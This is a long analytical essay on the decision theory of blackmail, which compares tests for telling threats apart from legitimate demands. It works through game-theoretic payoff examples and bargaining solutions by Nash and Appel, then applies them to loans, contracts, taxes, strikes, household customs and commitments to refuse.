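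The rule only works if refusal hurts the threatener enough. A Baron who would lose nothing by revealing the affair has *L* = 0, so the limit is 0 and the Countess should never pay him. If he would instead gain 5 by exposing her, no probability of payment can make his demand unprofitable, because refusal leaves him with 5, which is more than the 0 he would get by keeping quiet without payment. The formula then gives a limit of -1, and if the Countess took that as advice to refuse, he would certainly expose her.

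She also has to know his payoffs. If she pays 90% of the time because she thinks exposure would cost him 100, but it would cost him only 80, he gains 1 on average by threatening her. A strict refuser has a wider margin for error. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in.

One critic pointed out that somebody who followed this advice would stand still in front of a rolling boulder, since she doesn't know its payoffs either. A more serious worry was that threateners would try to look like boulders. Samin answered that one should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody sent because he expected people to swerve. That is sensible, but it brings back the problem of working out what would have happened anyway, because the Countess must decide whether she is facing a threatener or a natural hazard before she can use the formula.

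### Honest disagreement about what is fair

None of this explains where *F* comes from. The Countess's limit is 100/110 if the fair result gives the Baron nothing. If 10 is a fair price for his silence, *F* equals *G* and the limit becomes 1, so she pays every time. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) openly assumed a "magical" solution that picks out the fair result, and asked how an agent should use it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formal version of his idea, gives each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited, and takes these sets as inputs, like the payoffs.

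Two people can have different ideas of fairness without either trying to cheat. Yudkowsky's example uses four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With his payoffs, four rounds of mutual cooperation give (12, 12) and four rounds of mutual defection give (8, 8). If one player always cooperates and the other defects once, the first gets 9 and the second gets 14.

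Suppose the first player thinks a split of (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is. If the first player accepts (11, 13), others have a reason to adopt whatever idea of fairness suits them. If both refuse to compromise, they end up with (8, 8). Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would have under the fair one. They could therefore settle on (10, 11). Each gets less than it considers fair, so neither gains from a biased idea of fairness, but together they lose 3 of the 24 points available.

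Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule in the comments, under which each player gets what the other thinks he deserves. That gives (11, 12), which is better for both. wedrifid objected that the second player would then get 12 however little he assigned to the first, so he could punish the first for nothing. A player with a trace of spite would do exactly that. Yudkowsky's version makes unfairness cost something. (wedrifid added that punishing people in this way looks like blackmail itself, which is a separate problem.)

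Disagreement can do much more harm when the result of refusal is terrible. In the variant where the Baron loses 20 from exposure and the Countess loses 100, he sincerely believes in an even split and asks for 40, while she believes that silence should be free. With *F* = 0, *G* = 40 and *L* = 20, her limit is 20/60, so she pays him no more than a third of the time. At that limit, the affair comes out two-thirds of the time, and she loses 80 on average, including what she pays him.

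In Yudkowsky's story, the children play repeatedly until they agree about what is fair and few offers fail, but an adult can't safely copy them. One commenter asked whether someone whose offers often fail should change her idea of fairness, and noted that others could exploit her if she did. He thought that without such changes, the losses in complicated real disputes might be almost as bad as those from never giving in. Samin would let children adjust to each other, but not adults dealing with strangers of a very different kind.

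*Probabilistic Negotiation* also objects that accepting at random can't persuade a rational opponent to offer more than he would if he faced a fixed minimum, and that it tempts an optimist to make a low offer. The first point is true but not very damaging, because the method is meant to save something when an offer has already fallen short. The second is more serious, because a proposer who thinks the other player will accept a 6:4 split nine times in ten expects 5.4 from it, and so prefers it to an even split. He is wrong about the odds, and both players do worse as a result.

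### A second offer

The rule as stated also assumes that the proposer can't make another offer after a refusal. If he can, then with twelve sweets he could begin by asking to keep 11. The other child accepts with a probability of nearly 6/11, and if she refuses, he asks to keep 10, then 9, and so on. He never has to give her more than a fair share, and he usually gives her less.

The target could decide that after one refusal she will accept only a fair split, but Samin showed that this doesn't work either. Suppose someone with $10 to divide asks to keep $9, and the other player accepts about half the time. If she refuses, he offers an even split, which she accepts. On average he gets $7 and she gets $3, so he does better than if he had offered an even split at the start.

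Samin's solution is to refuse all the early offers, explain the method, bargain until the other side makes its real final offer, and only then accept or refuse at random. But people sometimes have good reasons to improve an offer. A seller may have tried another buyer and found that the object was worth less than he had thought. If the target ignores his second offer, she misses a good deal, but if she considers it, she gives every other seller a reason to start high. Nobody in the discussion found a way to distinguish sellers who had learned something new from those who had started high on purpose.

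Blackmailers can return after the target has paid. One commenter on Armstrong's examples noted that the owner of a unique object can sell it only once, but somebody with letters may have made copies. If paying the Baron once means paying him three times, *G* is 30 and the Countess's limit drops from 100/110 to 100/130, or about 77%. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about trade. A seller offered an unfairly low price might accept it but supply only half the quantity, so that the buyer gains less than he would have from a fair deal. The tactic fails if the buyer can get the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

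### What bargaining theory supplies

Economists have long studied fair division, so one might hope to take *F* from their work. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from the payoffs that each party gets if they fail to agree. He set out general conditions for a solution and showed that the only one that meets them is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains. If they can pay each other in money that both value equally, they split the gains evenly. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also reaches an even split, but with a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness makes the talks more likely to break down. A player who is more afraid of risk gets a smaller share.

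Splitting the gains from agreement evenly determines the payment *F* once we know the disagreement point, but Nash's first paper takes that point as given. Suppose exposure would cost the Baron 20 and the Countess 100. Under an even split, she should pay him 40 if disagreement leads to exposure, and nothing if it leads to silence.

In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the players determine the disagreement point themselves. Each first chooses a threat, which he must carry out if they fail to agree, and then states a demand. If both demands can be met together, the players receive what they asked for. Otherwise the threats take effect. In an earlier version, written for the RAND Corporation in 1950, Nash explains that the same solution follows both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

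When the players can pay each other money, the best threat is the one that maximizes the threatener's payoff minus the other player's. That rewards people for finding ways to hurt each other. In Alex Appel's example from *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, someone acquires an option that doesn't affect his own payoff but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. He can demand $500 for not using it, without ever having to carry out the threat.

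Appel looked for a solution that would reward threats less. The first idea was to consider only pairs of fallback plans that both sides would want to follow if the talks failed. The ordinary Baron would want to keep quiet, so silence would be the disagreement point and the Countess would owe him nothing. But many games have more than one such pair, and the parties would then have to bargain over which to use.

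Appel's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the simplest case, one party, the Baron, can act and the other can only pay. He brings about the outcome with the largest total payoff, and she pays him just enough to leave him as well off as if he had done whatever suited him best. When both can act, the calculation treats each in turn as the first to move and averages the results.

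For the simple case, Appel proves that no other solution meets five conditions:

- each party gets at least what it could guarantee alone;
- duplicate actions make no difference;
- the parties waste nothing;
- extra actions never hurt the party who can act;
- a free way to destroy the other's payoff earns nothing.

Applying both methods to three versions of the Baron gives the following payments. (The calculations are not Nash's or Appel's.)

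| Baron's payoff from exposure | Payment with Nash's threats | Payment under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| -100 | 0 | 0 |
| -20 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 52.50 | 5 |

The Countess would lose 100 by exposure in every row. The ROSE column looks like good advice, since she pays only the Baron who would really have exposed her, and only as much as he gives up. But the same calculation can leave honest sellers underpaid. A commenter imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and must either hand it over or throw it away. Under the ROSE value the customer should pay him a cent, which is less than the flour cost. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes. Appel also notes that when nothing can happen unless both sides agree on it, the value gives the more usual result, a sale price halfway between what the object is worth to each side.

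Blackmail raises a more serious problem, which Appel acknowledges. The ROSE value doesn't reward a threatener for harm he could do regardless of the target's actions, but it does reward a threat that depends on her reply. In the table, the Baron could only reveal the affair or stay silent. If we add "reveal unless she pays 10" to his moves, and paying 10 to hers, Appel's formula gives the original Baron 5, half of what he demanded. This is still an improvement on Nash's threats, because the reward depends on how much he asks for and not on how badly exposure would hurt her. Appel later reported a candidate that avoids rewarding the blackmailer, though much of it still had to be checked.

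Each method therefore needs to start from something that the Countess and the Baron could dispute: the disagreement point in Nash's first paper, the assumption that threats bind the people who make them in his second, and the list of moves for the ROSE value. All three use only the parties' payoffs and options, so a town that fines a shopkeeper for blocking the pavement would receive the same amount as a gang that does so, if their payoffs and options were the same.

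## Contracts, laws and customs as boundary cases

If a town's fine differs in kind from a gang's demand, the difference must come from something other than the payoffs. The obvious candidates are contracts, laws and customs. People use these to settle in advance what they can expect from one another, but they also enforce them with threats.

### Four tests on seven cases

The earlier sections produced four tests. A demand is blackmail under each if the following holds:

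- Cost: once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would hurt both sides.
- Default: carrying out the threat would leave the target worse off than the default, which here is whatever the contract, law or custom already gives her.
- Counterfactual: the threatener would not do the harmful act if he had been sure from the start that nobody would give in.
- Target's gain: the target does better if she is known to refuse.

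In the table, "yes" means blackmail. The cost column counts only the case at hand and leaves out any effect on other people.

| Case | Cost | Default | Counterfactual | Target's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that repossesses a house and recovers its money | no | no | yes | no |
| Lender who would lose money by enforcing a penalty | yes | no | yes | no |
| Armstrong's car painter | yes | open | yes | yes |
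| Partner who would gladly skip the laundry he usually does | no | yes | no | no |
| Strike or boycott that hurts the people taking part | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Prison for a murderer, to stop him killing again | no | no | no | no |
| Prison for unpaid tax, only to deter | yes | no | yes | no, for a lone refuser |

The murderer is the only case on which all four tests agree. The state has a reason to lock him up whether or not the prospect of prison ever deterred anyone.

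If the default were the situation just before the demand, every entry in the default column would be "yes", because at that point the homeowner has a house, the employer has a workforce and the murderer has his freedom. Using existing rules as the default avoids this, but bad rules can then give bad answers. For example, if a law obliged farmers to pay the local warlord, the entry in the warlord's row would be "no".

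The counterfactual column gives an odd result for the bank. A bank that was sure nobody would repay would make no loans, so it would never repossess anything. If we start the test on the day of the missed payment instead, the answer changes to "no", because the bank would still take the house to sell it.

When Samin proposed giving in to threats only some of the time, one reader warned that people who ignored all threats would also ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The reader suggested exempting any act that leaves the threatener no worse off than if he had never made the threat. Samin agreed, and justified paying rent on the similar grounds that a landlord evicts people to let the rooms to someone else. This exempts the bank in the table, but not a lender who would lose money by enforcing his penalty, even though borrowers may need that lender just as much.

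### A penalty the borrower wants

Suppose a lender advances 100 for a project that will bring the borrower 130, and she owes him 110 when it ends. If she doesn't pay, he may seize her workshop, which is worth 120 to her. Nobody else wants the tools, so he gets nothing for them, and the seizure costs him a further 5. (This example is invented.)

| Outcome | Borrower | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0 | 0 |
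| Loan, and she repays | 20 | 10 |
| Loan, she refuses and he seizes | 10 | -105 |
| Loan, she refuses and he does nothing | 130 | -100 |

If the borrower refuses to repay on the due date, the lender loses 100 by dropping the matter and 105 by seizing the workshop. He would rather drop it, so his threat meets both conditions of the cost test, like the Baron's. If she could count on him to drop it, she would keep the whole 130. But he can work that out before lending, so he makes no loan. She then misses a gain of 20 and he misses a gain of 10.

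If seizure is certain, she repays, because repaying gives her 20 and refusing gives her 10. Refusing saves her 110 but puts 120 at risk, so she repays only if the chance of seizure is above 110/120, or about 92%. If the courts enforced the clause nine times in ten, refusing would cost her 108 on average, less than the 110 it saves, and nobody who knew this would lend to her.

The Countess would like the Baron to be unable to bind himself, but the borrower would pay up to 20 for the lender to have that ability.

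A borrower wouldn't need a penalty for not repaying if the lender could reliably predict that she would repay without it. A functional decision theorist would want to be that sort of borrower. The penalty makes loans possible for people who would be tempted to keep the money, and for people who wouldn't be tempted but can't prove it.

### Consent and its limits

The loan suggests a further criterion, prior consent, under which a threat is not blackmail if the target agreed to be subject to it when she could have declined without suffering for it. Before the loan, the borrower willingly agrees to the penalty because she gains 20 if she borrows and repays, and 0 if there is no loan. The Countess would not have agreed to the Baron's letter in advance, because it leaves her with -10 instead of 0.

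People can also consent to a risk. Suppose the project may fail and bring in nothing, in which case the borrower cannot pay and loses her workshop. If *s* is the probability of success, her average gain is 20 × *s* - 120 × (1 - *s*), which is positive when *s* is above about 86%. The lender's average gain is 10 × *s* - 105 × (1 - *s*), which is positive when *s* is above about 91%. At 95%, she gains 13 on average and he gains 4.25, so both sign, even though one loan in twenty ends in a seizure that hurts them both. The threat of seizure cannot make her pay when she has no money, but if the lender cannot tell a failed project from a hidden profit, the clause has to apply in both cases.

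Agreement means little if the threatener extracted it. Suppose the Baron threatens the Countess into signing a contract to pay him 10 a year, with exposure as the penalty for missing a payment. Next year he can say that he is only enforcing a contract. The reply is that he got her signature by threatening her, so we need a test other than consent to classify his original demand. Prior consent can therefore only be an exception to a definition of blackmail.

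Loan sharks are a harder case. Someone who can't borrow elsewhere may agree that a lender can break her fingers if she doesn't pay, and may want him to believe that the threat works, for the same reason as the workshop owner. She could have declined and been no worse off than before she met him, so the criterion exempts him. People who object usually think that nobody should be able to pledge their fingers, or that he took advantage of her desperation. Both objections are reasonable, but they are compatible with her having consented.

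Most people never agreed to their country's taxes or criminal law. Samin suggested that anyone who thinks taxes are unfair can leave and pay different ones elsewhere. Another participant answered that this is difficult for Americans, who owe tax as citizens even when they live abroad. Even where leaving is easy, staying is weak evidence of consent, since a gang could also tell a shopkeeper that he is free to move to another street.

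One could also ask what people would have agreed to if asked. This helps with taxes, but the gang can use it too, by claiming that the shopkeepers would have agreed to pay for protection. That claim is true only if the street would be dangerous without the gang, so hypothetical consent still depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### The colour of the car

In 2013 Armstrong described a customer who consents to a contract but not to the demand that follows. A man agrees to make her a car for £100. He can paint it black for £1 or green for £150. She much prefers black, but they leave the colour out of the contract because it seems obvious that he won't spend £150 on paint for a £100 car. He then commits to painting it green unless she pays another £10.

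To complete the example, suppose a black car is worth £160 to her and a green one £120. Leaving aside his other costs, the payoffs in pounds are as follows.

| Outcome | Painter | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 0 |
| Black car for £100 | 99 | 60 |
| Black car for £110 | 109 | 50 |
| Green car for £100 | -50 | 20 |

If the default is no contract, even the green car leaves her 20 better off, and he is only selling an upgrade. He is also only selling an upgrade if the default is a car in whichever colour he likes, which is what she bought under the wording of the contract. But if the default is the black car they both expected, he is threatening to make her 40 worse off. The contract doesn't settle which default is right, so his row in the table of cases is marked "open".

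A natural way to fill the gap is to ask what they would have written if they had thought about it. They would have written "black", since green costs him £149 more and is worth £40 less to her. Armstrong also asked whether a less extreme price for green would make a difference. They would still choose black unless it cost at least £40 more than green, but they might have agreed on a different price. If black cost £21 and green cost £1, he might well have asked for £110 at the start, so by demanding another £10 he might only be restoring the bargain they would have made.

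The people who replied to Armstrong mostly considered the painter's motive. One called it blackmail regardless of what green paint cost, because the painter would have no reason to use green if he couldn't influence the customer. Another pointed out that he would have a reason if green were cheaper than black. A third asked why he wanted the £10. He might have a bucket of green paint that was about to go off, and be reluctant to spend £9 driving to the shop for black. A black car would then cost him £10 more than a green one, the exact amount he is asking for. Armstrong replied that his painter simply thought he could get away with it. The customer would receive the same demand whichever motive the painter had.

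Economists call this problem hold-up. One party spends money that will be wasted if the deal falls through, and the other then uses this to demand better terms. Contracts are vulnerable to it because nobody can write down every detail in advance.

Suppose the customer could spend £30 on fittings before the car is ready. They would be worth £45 to her in a black car and nothing in a green one, so she should buy them and gain £15. But once she has bought them, a green car would make her £85 worse off instead of £40, so the painter can ask for more. If he takes half of the extra £45, she is left with £22.50 from fittings that cost her £30. She foresees this and doesn't buy them, so the £15 gain is lost.

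Hold-up therefore also reduces the total to be shared, so before signing, the painter himself might agree to a clause forbidding such demands. With the loan, by contrast, before signing, both parties want the threat to be allowed. Yet when they make their threats, the painter and the lender each announce an action that would hurt themselves as well as the other party, so the cost test can't distinguish the two cases.

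Elhauge explains that when a change to a contract for goods gives one side more and the other nothing new, American courts treat it as binding only if the parties made it in good faith. For other contracts, such a change must be fair in view of circumstances that the parties did not anticipate, and the official guidance calls for "an objectively demonstrable reason". A sudden rise in the price of black paint might qualify, but a painter merely noticing that nobody wrote down the colour would not.

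### Punishments that only deter

Criminal law and taxation are harder to defend by prior consent, so some people have looked for a limit on the punishments instead. The serial fiction in which Yudkowsky's schoolchildren divide sweets describes dath ilan, an imaginary society whose government imposes only penalties it would still have reason to impose after somebody has broken the law. Its founders thought that ideally rational people would ignore other threats, and that a state should not depend on its citizens being less rational than they could be.

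In a discussion of the story, one reader distinguished the cases by whether an act makes sense even if nobody changes their behaviour because of it. Exiling murderers does, because it protects everyone else even if it deters nobody. Another society in the story crucifies people who don't pay their taxes. If this doesn't persuade anyone to pay, the state gains nothing and has to pay for "some wood and nails".

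The counterfactual test, applied to governments, gives different answers for different penalties within a single legal system. Seizing unpaid tax from a bank account passes the test if it brings in more than it costs. Imprisoning someone for unpaid tax fails if it costs more than he owed, unless the government has another reason to imprison him. This fits Miotto's approach, which settles whether legal systems threaten their citizens by asking whether particular acts of legal authorities count as conditional threats.

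Samin concluded that it makes sense for real societies to imprison people so that they can't commit more crimes, but that a punishment that exists only to deter "won't work on smarter agents". The objection is that a state often has good reason to carry out deterrent punishments anyway. Suppose prosecuting one tax evader costs 50, but letting him off would lead ten other people to stop paying 10 each. The state would lose 100 by letting him off, so it does better to prosecute, and a lone citizen who refuses on principle will end up in court. One participant in the discussion had concluded that refusing to pay tax some of the time, as Samin's method might suggest, wouldn't help him, because the government is far stronger and almost everyone else pays.

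The state's reason to follow through explains why one person should pay, but it doesn't show that the demand is legitimate, because a gang that smashes one shopkeeper's windows to keep ten others paying can have the same reason.

A more important objection is that deterrence can benefit the people it restrains. Suppose a hundred citizens can each contribute 10 to flood defences, and every 1 spent brings benefits worth 2, shared equally. If all of them pay, each receives 20 and gains 10. A citizen who doesn't pay saves 10 and loses only 0.20 in benefits, so each is 9.80 better off not paying, whatever the others do. But if nobody pays, there are no defences and nobody gains. A reliable penalty of more than 9.80 would give each citizen a reason to pay. Every citizen could vote for it, even if punishing an evader always cost the state more than it recovered.

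Like the borrower, these citizens do better under a credible threat against themselves. *Crime and punishment* describes a system of deterrence as an attempt to guarantee in advance that anyone who commits a crime will be punished. Such a guarantee can be worth having even if the state would prefer to break it in every case.

Another participant made this point against Samin, arguing that if people want less crime, a cleverer population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as we do. Samin answered that smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly instead of giving in to its threats. That may be true of unfair punishments, but people have no reason to overthrow a government for enforcing the flood tax they voted for. Samin's reply also moves the argument from deterrence to fairness.

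The story itself seems less strict than the rule suggests. As one reader recalled it, a person in dath ilan whose shirt is stolen will spend more on finding the thief than the shirt is worth, because there will be less theft overall if the first victim does this than if only the tenth does. The pursuit therefore makes sense mainly for its effect on other thieves. If that counts as acceptable, the society relies on some deterrence.

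The flood example is little help in classifying the demands of a ruler who collects the same tax but spends it on a palace. His citizens face the same penalty for not paying and get nothing for their money. So we can't put all taxes in one category, and have to ask what the payers receive in return. One forum participant sensibly described tax as a mixture of a willing trade, a solution to a collective problem and a threat.

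*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay on AI policy, begins with a different answer to the claim that tax is just robbery. It argues that lawful force, at least in a well-run state, is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Citizens are supposed to know that they can pay their taxes and not get shot. This is an advantage of living under laws, but it doesn't distinguish a state from an orderly gang that comes every Friday and never hurts anyone who has paid. The essay accepts that such force can still be unjust, as when a peasant must give up two-thirds of his harvest for very little in return.

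Governments also make conditional demands on each other, and courts sometimes have to classify them. In 2012 the United States Supreme Court considered a law expanding Medicaid, a public health insurance programme that the states run partly with federal money. States that refused the expansion stood to lose their existing Medicaid funding, and the Court ruled that this was coercion. Elhauge considers the threat contrived because he thinks Congress would have continued the old funding if it had been unable to attach the condition. He adds that where a government can simply order something, the question of coercion doesn't arise, because the order would be lawful without anyone's agreement. A court can therefore enforce an ordinary tax without deciding whether the demand resembles blackmail, but a decision theorist still has to decide.

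### Strikes and boycotts

Strikers usually lose their wages, and as Bayern pointed out, they strike to influence their employer. The employer also does better if the union knows that he won't pay. A strike is therefore blackmail under three of the four tests. Only the default test gives a different answer, and only if the default is set by a law that lets people stop work. Someone who wants to refuse all blackmail but thinks strikes are sometimes justified will have to rely on that law, or on a view about fair wages.

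Workers who threaten to leave for a better offer are only giving a warning, like the buyer with a cheaper supplier. But suppose workers who earn 100 a week and have no other offer go on strike for 105. They lose 100 for every week on strike, and they stay out only because they expect the company to give in. The company's refusal can have the same form. If it would lose 200 a week without them and couldn't hire anyone else, it would rather pay the extra 5 than do without them, and it holds out only because it expects them to come back. An employer who calls the strike blackmail for this reason would have to call his own refusal to raise wages blackmail too.

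People also join boycotts for different reasons. Some customers avoid a business because they can't bear the way it treats people, and would do so even if they had no hope of changing it. Others would prefer to shop there but travel farther to shop elsewhere to put pressure on the owner. The business loses the same sales in both cases, and many boycotters probably have both motives.

A participant in the discussion of dath ilan defended something close to a one-person boycott. A nearby shop charges $5 more than a distant one, but going to the distant one costs $6 in time and petrol. A shopper who considers only today's purchase pays the extra $5. If he predictably makes the journey instead, he loses $1 each time, but the nearby shop has a reason not to charge the extra $5.

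Another participant replied that bringing the goods closer might cost the shop $5. Then it can't afford to charge less, and it will close if enough people refuse to pay. The shopper will then spend $6 on every journey, having refused to pay $5 to avoid it. The shopper's threat would look the same to a shop that was overcharging and to one that was only covering its costs. He needs to know the shop's costs to tell whether he is resisting exploitation or punishing somebody for providing a useful service.

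### Household customs

Customs can be even less precise than contracts, since they are often unwritten. One answer to Armstrong's request for examples described a couple dividing the housework, where laundry is more work than dishes. If it is unclear who does which today, "if you do the dishes I will do the laundry" is an ordinary proposal. But suppose one partner always does the laundry by custom, and only the dishes are undecided. If that partner says "unless you do the dishes, I won't do laundry", the person who proposed the example would call it blackmail.

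The two statements describe nearly the same choice, but they differ because the custom determines the default. In the first case, neither person has a claim to the other's work. In the second, the partner threatens to withdraw something the other already counts on.

One reply called the second case "more theft than blackmail", because a partner who stops doing the laundry avoids a chore he dislikes. Unlike the car painter, he isn't hurting himself to put pressure on someone. This is why the laundry case gets a "yes" in the table only under the default test. If the partner wants clean clothes himself and would do the washing anyway, his threat is much more like the painter's.

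People can also exploit a custom, or the lack of one, without making any demand. In another of Armstrong's stories, two siblings live in a desert with their mother, who will die unless one of them stays to shade her. One is about to leave for Olympus, but the other slips away first, knowing that whoever is left will feel obliged to stay. A commenter pointed out that the same thing happens in real life with two daughters and an ageing mother.

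The same commenter wouldn't call this blackmail, because the sibling who leaves has acted without asking for anything. But if the other sibling would have abandoned the mother regardless, the first might well have stayed, so the departure depends on the other giving in. Another participant suggested that when both have an equal claim to leave, the default should be a coin toss, and that leaving without one is blackmail. A family with a settled custom, such as the youngest staying, wouldn't need the coin toss because it would already have an agreed default, though the youngest might think it unfair.

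Customs need enforcing too. Suppose everyone in a village helps with everyone else's harvest. If one farmer stays at home, his neighbours don't help him the following year. That saves them a day's work, so under the cost test, telling him they won't help is at most a warning. Suppose they also stop buying his milk, which is the cheapest in the village, and refuse to speak to anyone who still buys it. This hurts them as well as him, and they do it only because they expect it to keep people helping with the harvest, so it is blackmail under both the cost test and the counterfactual test.

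The custom alone can't settle the matter. If it includes the rule about milk, then a farmer who shirks has no claim to his neighbours' business, and their refusal to buy his milk doesn't make him worse off than the default. But the Friday gang could defend breaking windows in the same way. The village has a better defence if the farmer gains more from help with his own harvest than he loses by helping with the others, and would have chosen to join such an arrangement knowing its penalties. A farmer with no harvest of his own would gain nothing from the arrangement, and losing his milk sales would penalise him for declining to work for his neighbours for free.

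## Is a commitment to refuse itself a threat?

Villagers who stop buying a farmer's milk to change his behaviour accept a loss in order to influence him. A target who announces that she will never pay a blackmailer does much the same thing. If her announcement is itself a threat, a blackmailer who follows the advice to refuse all threats will ignore it.

To apply the four tests to the Countess's announcement, we have to swap the roles. She now demands that the Baron leave her alone and threatens to refuse to pay.

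| Test | Is "I will never pay" a threat? | The answer assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | yes | the Baron has bound himself to reveal the affair if she refuses |
| Default | no | the default leaves her money with her |
| Counterfactual | yes | she would pay if she could not influence him |
| Target's gain | yes | she would pay a Baron who was sure to ignore her |

If the Baron has already bound himself, her refusing leaves both of them worse off than her paying would, so her announcement that she will refuse is a threat under the cost test. If he has not, he would rather keep quiet after a refusal, so refusing saves her 10 and her announcement is only a warning.

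For the counterfactual test, suppose she were sure that, whatever policy she adopted, he would threaten her and reveal the affair if she didn't pay. She would then pay. She plans to refuse only because she expects the plan to influence him, just as he plans to reveal the affair only because he expects that plan to influence her.

In the target's-gain test, the target is now the Baron, since he receives the demand. If he leaves her alone, he gets 0. If she knows that he will threaten her regardless, and she would pay in that case, he gets 10. He therefore gains by being known to ignore her demand, so it counts as blackmail. But if she would refuse even then, ignoring her demand gets him -100, and it does not count as blackmail.

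By the same test, the Baron's own demand isn't blackmail either if he would threaten the Countess whatever her policy and expose her if she refused, because she then does better if she is known to pay. Whichever of them is too stubborn to respond to the other is not blackmailing under this test, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it against stubborn blackmailers.

Only the default test gives the answer most people would want, which is that a commitment to refuse is not a threat. The Baron had no claim to the Countess's money before he wrote, and a refusal on its own takes nothing from him. He loses 100 only when he carries out his own threat. But this answer depends on a default in which her money is hers to keep. The gang that has collected every Friday for twenty years could say that a shopkeeper who stops paying leaves it worse off than usual.

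### A reason for the exception

Suppose the Baron and the Countess both follow the rule "never give in to a threat", and each counts the other's announcement as a threat. He threatens her despite her vow to refuse, she refuses despite his letter, and they each lose 100. Anyone who recommends the rule to everybody therefore needs a definition under which her vow isn't a threat. They can't simply stipulate this, because the Baron could just as easily stipulate that his letter isn't a threat.

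One participant in a forum discussion proposed that a threat is an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational people could get, by making others get less. Ignoring threats would then be harmless, because both sides could still reach the result they would have coordinated on. But the Baron and the Countess could coordinate on silence for free or silence for a payment of 10, and neither is better for both of them, so the proposal works only if we already know which is fair.

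Another participant suggested that people make a threat when they do something because the other party dislikes it. Someone who builds a road through a house because the way round is longer isn't threatening the owner, but someone who would have gone round if the owner hadn't minded is. This definition wrongly classes the Countess's refusal as a threat, since she refuses the ordinary Baron because exposure would hurt him and would pay a hateful Baron who would enjoy exposure. When somebody asked whether a player who rejects unfair splits in the ultimatum game is making a threat, the participant couldn't say.

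A better reason is that the Countess's vow harms no one who leaves her alone, whereas the Baron's policy makes her 10 worse off even though she has done nothing to him. This justifies treating the two commitments differently if we accept being left alone as the default. It doesn't give the Baron a reason to back down, even if he agrees that he is the blackmailer.

### The mayor and the crime boss

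In a story from another forum discussion, a newly elected mayor has dark secrets that many people plan to use to blackmail her. She has a hypnotist implant an unbreakable suggestion that she must never give in, and she streams the session live. The would-be blackmailers give up, and every new mayor copies her until one receives a video on election night. It shows a hypnotist hypnotizing the local crime boss to blackmail her even if she has the usual treatment. If she then has the treatment, she only ensures that the crime boss will carry out his threat.

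If the mayor pays, the boss gains 20 and she loses 10. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he loses 1 and she loses 100. If he makes no threat, both get 0. The boss can either threaten the mayor only if she would pay or threaten her whether or not she would pay. The mayor can either pay or refuse.

| (Boss, mayor) | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only if it pays | (20, -10) | (0, 0) |
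| Threaten regardless | (20, -10) | (-1, -100) |

This game has two equilibria, pairs of policies in which neither party could do better by changing only its own.

- "Only if it pays, refuse" gives (0, 0). The boss would get -1 by switching to threatening regardless, and the mayor would get -10 by switching to paying.
- "Regardless, pay" gives (20, -10). The mayor would get -100 by switching to refusing, and the boss would still get 20 if he switched.

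Refusing blackmail works in the first equilibrium, but in the second the boss has made refusal pointless. Each party can justify its policy by pointing to the other party's policy.

The table does offer slight support for the mayor's side. If her policy is already fixed, threatening regardless never earns the boss more than threatening only if it pays, and it earns him less if her policy is to refuse, so he would choose it only to change what she does.

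But the hint disappears if she can react to him. Suppose she adopts a third policy of paying a boss who threatens regardless and refusing any other. She then gets -10 against the first and 0 against the second, and neither of her original policies does better against either. A boss who knows this gets 20 by threatening regardless and 0 otherwise, so he goes to the hypnotist. Now the mayor is the one who could improve her position only by being stubborn. She would have to refuse every boss, which does worse against one who has already bound himself, in the hope that bosses will stop binding themselves.

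She loses 10 by paying, whichever boss she faces, but loses 100 by refusing only if he threatens regardless. If she doesn't know which boss he is, she should therefore pay when the chance of an unconditional threat is above 10/100, or 10%, as with the Countess.

The boss can make a similar calculation, though the original discussion doesn't include it. Suppose a fraction *r* of mayors will refuse whatever happens, and the rest will pay only a boss who threatens regardless. If he binds himself to threaten regardless, he gains 20 × (1 - *r*) - *r* on average, which is positive when *r* is below 20/21, or about 95%. For the Baron, who stands to gain 10 and lose 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%.

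A few stubborn Countesses can protect all the others from Barons, but nearly every mayor would have to be stubborn to discourage the boss. The boss is more dangerous than a Baron because he loses so little by carrying out his threat. Refusing only some of the time doesn't help the mayor much either, since she could pay him at most one time in 21 without making his threat profitable.

### Who takes whose policy as given

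The Baron and the boss both win when the other party takes their policy as given and chooses the best reply to it. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong says Yudkowsky calls this position a "superior epistemic vantage".

One commenter objected that the Baron's advantage isn't a matter of knowledge, which seems correct. In Armstrong's formal version, the Countess can run the Baron's program and see exactly which tactic he will choose. She knows as much as he does, but he uses his knowledge to choose a policy, while she uses hers only to choose a reply to it.

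The Baron and the Countess can't both hold this position over each other. He holds it only if he considers different tactics while she takes his choice as given, and she holds it only if the roles are reversed. If both held it, each would have to be right that the other had stopped adjusting, even though both were still adjusting.

A third party can deter the Baron, though. Armstrong gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who says he will shoot the Baron if he adopts either tactic that would reveal the affair after a refusal. If the Baron takes this as given, he keeps quiet and asks for nothing. The Archduke's promise to shoot would probably also count as a threat under the cost test, since carrying it out would likely be bad for the Archduke.

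Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that the Baron wins only if he has the superior position, and that nobody had shown that a Countess couldn't escape the inferior one. Armstrong answered that if she could stop taking the Baron's tactic as given, she had never taken it as given. They seem to be answering different questions. As Armstrong says, a program that always adapts to the Baron's tactic can't also be one that doesn't, but Yudkowsky was asking which program it is better to be.

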